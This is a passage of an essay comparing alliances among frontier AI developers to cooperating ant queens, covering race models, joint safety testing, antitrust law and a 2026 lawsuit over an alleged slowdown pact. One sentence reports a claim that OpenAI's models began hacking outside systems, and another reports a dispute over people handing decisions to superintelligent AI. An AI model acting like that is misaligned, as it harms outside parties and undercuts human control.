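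That happened after the two companies had tested each other's models and before they published the results later the same month. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for safety evaluations. It evidently kept safety testing, where the two were partners, separate from their commercial competition. Ant queens in a sealed nest have no such separation, because everything they share contributes to the same final contest.

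The companies also took opposite sides in American elections. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million of their own money to Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Seven months later Brockman and Amodei both signed the White House accord, Brockman on behalf of OpenAI.

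The quarrel had become more personal by the end of November. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported that some Anthropic staff thought people would eventually hand decisions to superintelligent AI, and often should. Altman and Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, publicly defended human control without naming Anthropic. Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to give up their free will, and Axios stood by its story. The planned Authority has to define safe AI, so a public dispute between two of its founders over whether people or AI should be in charge bears more directly on its work than a dispute over customers would.

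None of these acts is known to have ended a joint project. They are also milder than the equivalent acts among ant queens. A developer that loses access to a rival's model can still use its own, but a queen that loses her brood usually has too little in reserve to start again.

### Testing the four claims

Most of these arrangements are too young to have ended, and the table shows how little can yet be said about why they would.

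| Arrangement | Could one member replace what another adds? | Terms for leaving | Has the danger passed? | State on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter promise (2018) | Does not apply, since one company made it | None | No | Unused |
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Partly | None published | No | In operation |
| Tests of each other's models (2025) | Partly | None needed | No | Finished as planned |
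| Standards at the Linux Foundation (2025) | No, since their value comes from wide use | Free to leave | No danger named | In operation |
| Sharing evidence of copying (2026) | No, since each sees only its own customers | None published | No | No sign of an end |
| Standards Authority (planned 2026) | No, since each supplies its own restraint | None published | No | Apparently not launched |
| White House accord (2026) | Little to replace, since each polices itself | Voluntary | No | Standards due by 31 January 2027 |

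None of the threats behind these alliances has passed, so it is not yet known whether the alliances would end with them. Only the joint tests have finished, and they finished because the work was done. Even the Forum, the oldest alliance with several members, has lasted less than three and a half years, whereas SEMATECH was five years old when its first members left.

The evidence on the first claim, that rivals cooperate because of a shared danger, is mixed. The companies shared technical standards without a danger to prompt them, and they gave up little and all benefited. But whenever they agreed to give up something they would rather keep, such as private evidence about their customers or the freedom to release a model at will, they were concerned about a danger. A threat may therefore matter more for cooperation that requires sacrifice than for cooperation in general.

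There is no good measure of the second claim, that members hold back. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI had information that would have been useful to other developers, but it is unknown whether OpenAI shared any of it. The best evidence would come from comparing what a developer knew about its own failures with what it told its partners and when. Only the companies, or an auditor with access to both records, could make that comparison.

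Testing the third claim requires someone to name the breaking point in advance. Under the theory, the Authority should break down when one founder has a lead that the others cannot close, or when the Authority first asks the leader to wait. The sharing of evidence about copying should end when a member finds a defence that works without the others. If these events happen and the alliances continue, the ant model will have failed a fair test. If the founders fall out before either event, over human control for example, the model will have been right that the alliance would not last but wrong about the timing.

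The fourth claim is that one member takes everything, but in the autumn of 2026 the industry looked far from having a single winner. According to Basu, Anthropic's prospectus for its public share offering set out a path to a valuation above 2 trillion dollars, while OpenAI was seeking to raise at least 30 billion at a valuation of about 1.4 trillion. Companies that investors value this highly can afford to continue for some time. This doesn't rule out a single winner later, since a fire ant nest can also have several healthy queens a week before its first workers emerge.

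## Where companies differ from queens in ways that change the prediction

A queen inherits most of her behaviour, while the head of a company can read about ant queens and decide to act differently. The economist Edith Penrose made this objection more generally in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952). Other economists had described firms as organisms with life cycles, or as competitors in a struggle that only the fittest survive. Penrose answered that people run firms for their own reasons and can change the conditions in which the firms compete. She thought that treating an innovation as a chance mutation leaves out its best explanation, that somebody was trying to achieve something.

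Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that selection works on firms even if their managers foresee nothing. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on random roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, though none of them knew about the petrol. Likewise, the firms that survive are those that made a profit, whether through skill or luck, and other firms copy them. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed the idea in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), where a firm's routines act like genes and profitable routines spread as the firms that use them grow.

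There are too few frontier developers for this kind of selection to have shaped how they treat their partners. But the same reasoning about when to join and when to fight still applies, because a manager can also work out that a partner has become redundant. Penrose's objection therefore matters mainly for timing. Queens may fight in response to a cue, such as the presence of workers, whereas a company can forecast that its partner will become redundant and may leave before then. It can also foresee the damage a break would do and guard against it.

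### Can several developers share the prize?

The forecast of a final fight assumes a prize that only one partner can have. But in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI were all selling competing models, and a customer could pay for several at once. In September, the media scholar Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and had made a profit two quarters in a row. Its lead had not put any of the others out of business. Companies that can all survive have much less reason to destroy one another than queens do.

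Self-improving AI could turn a small lead in time into a large lead in ability, if each improvement speeds up the next. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that progress became drastically faster around the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months in his main scenario, but a developer reaches the halfway point after about 15. A rival three months behind would be only about halfway when the leader finished.

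This gap might not last, since the rival would finish about three months later. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to use those months to secure something its rivals could not get afterwards, such as most of the customers or the chips. Nobody knows whether three months would be long enough.

#### The first race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early formal model of such a contest. It predates the present companies' products and assumes that the first powerful AI decides everything. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to the safety level the team chose.

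Suppose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader can afford a safety level equal to its lead. With a lead of 0.3 and a safety level of 0.3, the runner-up could overtake only by cutting its own safety below zero. If the leader chose 0.5, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.2, and would try. When no team knows any capability, including its own, each weighs safety against its average chance of winning. Working through the two cases gives these results:

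| Teams | Chance of avoiding disaster if nobody knows any capability | Average chance if everybody knows all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. Information about rivals' progress also makes it more dangerous, because teams that know the race is close cut safety the most, and this outweighs the extra caution of a leader who knows it is far ahead.

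The result on information suggests that sharing evidence about models can be risky for an alliance, but it depends on the race happening only once. Gan describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a common risk of disaster, and hiding capabilities makes it harder for them to sustain a slower pace. A likely reason for the difference is that a firm in a long race can use information to check whether its rival has kept to an agreed pace, as well as to decide how much safety to give up. Real developers release one model after another, so their situation is closer to the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model. They might still do best to share evidence of safety work more freely than evidence of how close the race is.

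#### How much of the haste comes from the contest

Gan separates the reasons why three racing developers would go faster than a common rule would allow. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Slowing down gives safety research more time, which usually lowers the cumulative hazard, the monthly risks of catastrophe added together. A developer accepts one more month of delay only if the industry's cumulative hazard falls by enough. With three developers racing, it must fall by 8.3 percentage points. Gan's inputs reproduce that figure in this sum:

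$$N r + \pi \kappa (N-1) = 3(0.25) + 0.5(7.5)(2) \approx 8.3$$

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the percentage by which each discounts the future every month, *π* is the share of a developer's stake that depends on the contest, and *κ* is how strongly an earlier finish improves its position. The discount rate counts three times because each developer bears only a third of the danger it adds. Under a common rule, no developer improves its position by hurrying and all of the danger is taken into account, so only the discount rate of 0.25 remains. The same period then lasts 69 months, compared with 18 in the race, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 4.1 per cent.

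The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points. With five developers the sum is about 16, because there are more rivals to lose ground to. In the Spanish joint ventures, by contrast, competitors stayed longer when there were at least four partners. Each extra partner brings resources to a venture, while an extra developer in a race mainly adds to the pressure to hurry.

These figures show how much could depend on the prize, but they don't measure the real contest. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research, so the contest accounts for whatever haste his other causes don't explain. Removing the contest first closes more than nine-tenths of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule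 if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, but only 69 per cent of the gap if that chance is 25 per cent. The 69 per cent falls to 44 per cent when Gan averages over the order in which he removes the causes.

#### Players who fall behind

Laboratory races add an incentive that the ants would not lead one to expect. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a two-company game that Domingos and Han devised. In each round a company can develop safely, which costs money and moves it forward by 1, or unsafely, which moves it forward by 1.5 and adds to its own risk of a setback. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a one-in-five chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The leader takes the prize, and tied leaders split it. A company tied with a cautious rival can therefore take the whole prize instead of half by developing unsafely for one round, if the race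 ends before the rival responds.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. In an ant nest, the stronger queen has the most to gain from starting a fight. An agreement among developers to be careful might instead fail when a weaker member decides that caution is keeping it behind. The game gave players no way to make a binding agreement, so it shows the temptation to develop unsafely but not how well an alliance could resist it.

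### What happens to the loser

A queen that loses the final fight dies, but AI companies that fall behind have fared better. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the founders and most of the staff of the chatbot developer Inflection AI, which continued as a smaller business. When OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf fell through in July 2025, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and another AI company, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf.

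A better outcome for the loser can make a break more or less likely, depending on who pays for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two partners can split a prize of 1 equally, and that each loses 0.05 in time and customers if they break up. The table shows how likely a partner must be to win before it gains from a break.

| What the loser receives | Who pays | A break pays if the chance of winning is above |
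|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | 55 per cent |
| 0.3 | The winner | 62.5 per cent |
| 0.3 | An outsider | 36 per cent |

When the winner has to buy the loser out, there is less to gain from winning, so the alliance is more stable. When an outsider pays, both partners can gain from a break, even if each expects to win only half the time. Microsoft and Inflection fit the second case better, and so do Google and Cognition. Competition authorities would also probably resist one leading developer buying another. This evidence suggests that because losing companies fare better than losing queens, their alliances are more likely to break up, but the breaks are less destructive.

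A break between allied companies is less final than one between queens. A company can raise new money, return to the market and join another alliance, even one with its former rival. In Gan's model, however, a catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's stake, so there would be no buyer for the losers.

### Exit terms, repeated dealings and outside checks

Companies can agree in advance on how to end an alliance, but queens cannot. In the earlier example of a first-strike advantage, two equal queens both attacked because attacking an unprepared partner yielded 0.27 and peace yielded only 0.25. Suppose a contract required six months' notice before either partner could leave. The other partner could then prepare, the fight would be even, and each would expect 0.225, which is less than peace yields. A notice period alone could therefore keep equal partners together. The AI companies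 have not published such terms for any of their alliances.

Repeated dealings can have a similar effect. Suppose the safety-testing choice from the earlier example returns with every new model, and each developer stops testing for good once the other skips. A developer that skips first gains 9 once (51 instead of 42) but loses 7 in every later round (35 instead of 42). Testing is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is at least 56 per cent.

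Foresight can therefore shorten an alliance as well as lengthen it. If both developers think there is more than a 44 per cent chance that the next model will settle the contest, their agreement to test fails now, before anyone has a decisive lead. A queen who responds only to a cue cannot anticipate the end in this way. Companies that expected AI to improve itself rapidly might end their alliance because of a forecast, even a mistaken one.

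Each developer must also be able to see whether its rival has kept the bargain. Amodei's September essay proposes embedded evaluators, outside experts with an employee's access who would check training as well as finished models, verify that a company was keeping its commitments, and report incidents. His precedent is the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic adopted this first step without waiting for its rivals. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments.

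In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share offering. An evaluator without legal powers can still make it harder to cheat in secret, which is necessary for the example of repeated testing to work, but it cannot stop a company that is willing to break the agreement openly.

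In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says that a good example also puts pressure on rivals. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". His evidence comes from his own recruiting and concerns practices that are easier for rivals to copy than a slowdown. In Gan's model, when one developer adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less of the safety benefit than it would under a common rule.

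### Courts, regulators and the charge of forming a cartel

Cooperating queens have no courts or police to enforce or forbid an agreement. Developers do, and a binding limit on the speed of development would need courts and police to enforce it. Courts will not enforce a contract that breaks competition law, so an agreement to slow down might be both illegal and unenforceable.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without a detailed inquiry into their effects. They assess most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Joint safety testing and shared warnings would probably fall under the rule of reason. An industry-wide pause is riskier. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google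 Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reports that some legal experts think it could count as a restriction of output.

A good motive may not protect rivals that agree to limit competition. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and rivals may not decide otherwise for themselves.

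Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly bans agreements that restrict competition and makes them void, but it includes a written exception. An agreement is exempt if it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Safer AI could count as a benefit to consumers, but developers would have to show that they could not achieve it with a smaller restriction. The EU's chief competition enforcer would probably be hard to persuade, having argued in September 2026 that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

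#### Missing guidance

American companies have had little official advice on collaborating with competitors since December 2024, when the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, withdrew the guidelines they had issued in 2000. The law firm Cadwalader explains that the agencies considered the guidelines out of step with later court decisions and with advances in computing and economics. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented from the withdrawal. On 23 February 2026 the agencies began a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines, with information sharing among its topics, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) notes that the agencies were still working on the replacement in July.

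Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint testing and information sharing even when they are clearly beneficial. But the lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement. One expert noted that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that suppress competition.

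#### The request for help and the response

Amodei's September essay asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety, through a standards body or by issuing waivers from competition law. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had already introduced a bill in July that would exempt some safety cooperation. The companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Ferguson had said in September that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for regulation and an exemption together, because he thought the combination would protect them from new competitors.

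Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI developer Cohere, called the proposed cooperation "a cartel by another name". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to suit the companies it is meant to control. According to Fortune (2026), he says Anthropic uses fear to obtain rules that only it could easily meet, at the expense of start-ups and developers who publish their models openly. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that cheap copies of their drugs never reach the market.

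The companies answer that small developers are not the target. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all want to regulate only the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require audits of only the top developers. Its head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said he did not expect to need a waiver, because airlines already share sensitive safety information and the Obama administration allowed companies to share information about cyberattacks. Amodei adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

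These replies are stronger for testing than for a slowdown. Airlines share accident reports, but they do not agree to develop new aircraft more slowly. A rule limited to the most capable models would spare most small companies, but it could still bind an open developer that came close to the frontier. That is a safety concern because, in Gan's model, if every developer published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of a common rule. Real open releases come late and leave out much of the research, so their effect would be weaker, but rules that discouraged them could still make racing more worthwhile.

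The critics also do not need to prove bad faith. On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint relies on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake, according to Stan (2026), *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei wrote that some talks would need a waiver, Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one, and Lehane confirmed the next day that the companies had been working together for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat this sequence as an offer, an acceptance and a sign that the companies knew the legal risk. They want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged coordination. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic,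 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

#### What an enforcer would have to enforce

In Gan's model, audits would achieve less than a common limit on the speed of capability research. Requiring every developer to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, rather than the 5 per cent in his main scenario, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 per cent. A common speed limit lowers it to 4.1 per cent. He therefore expects that the White House accord, which provides for audits but sets no speed limit, will not slow the race. The speed limit helps most in his model, but it is also the measure most likely to break competition law if the companies adopt it themselves.

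A government could impose such a limit without a private agreement. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, along with compulsory testing and embedded evaluators. The companies disagree about who should enforce the rules. In July, according to Axios, Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block releases from its first day. Hassabis preferred his proposed body modelled on FINRA, while Altman wanted a US-led international forum that would use access to frontier models and markets to make countries and companies comply.

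### Which differences prolong an alliance

Each difference could work in either direction, depending on conditions that an observer can check.

| Difference from ant queens | Would help an alliance last | Would bring its end forward or make it sharper |
|---|---|---|
| The prize can be divided | Several developers keep selling side by side | Self-improving AI gives one a lead that the others cannot close |
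| Losers can survive | The winner must buy the loser out | Outsiders rescue losers, though the break then does less harm |
| Partners can plan | Notice periods, repeated dealings and outside checks | Partners come to expect that the next model will decide the contest |
| Outsiders have power | A law binds every developer | A court or regulator forbids the agreement |

The prize probably matters most, because the influence of plans and contracts depends on it. A developer that expects to win everything before a notice period ends or future dealings take place has little reason to care about either. In that case the companies would resemble queens more closely than they do now, and their alliance could break earlier because they could anticipate the break.

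Only outside enforcement could hold an alliance together once a partner was no longer useful and the prize could no longer be shared. Outsiders could also end an alliance that every member wanted to keep. If the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit won the order they asked for, the companies would have to stop coordinating their pace, even if the danger was growing and each still needed the others to hold back.
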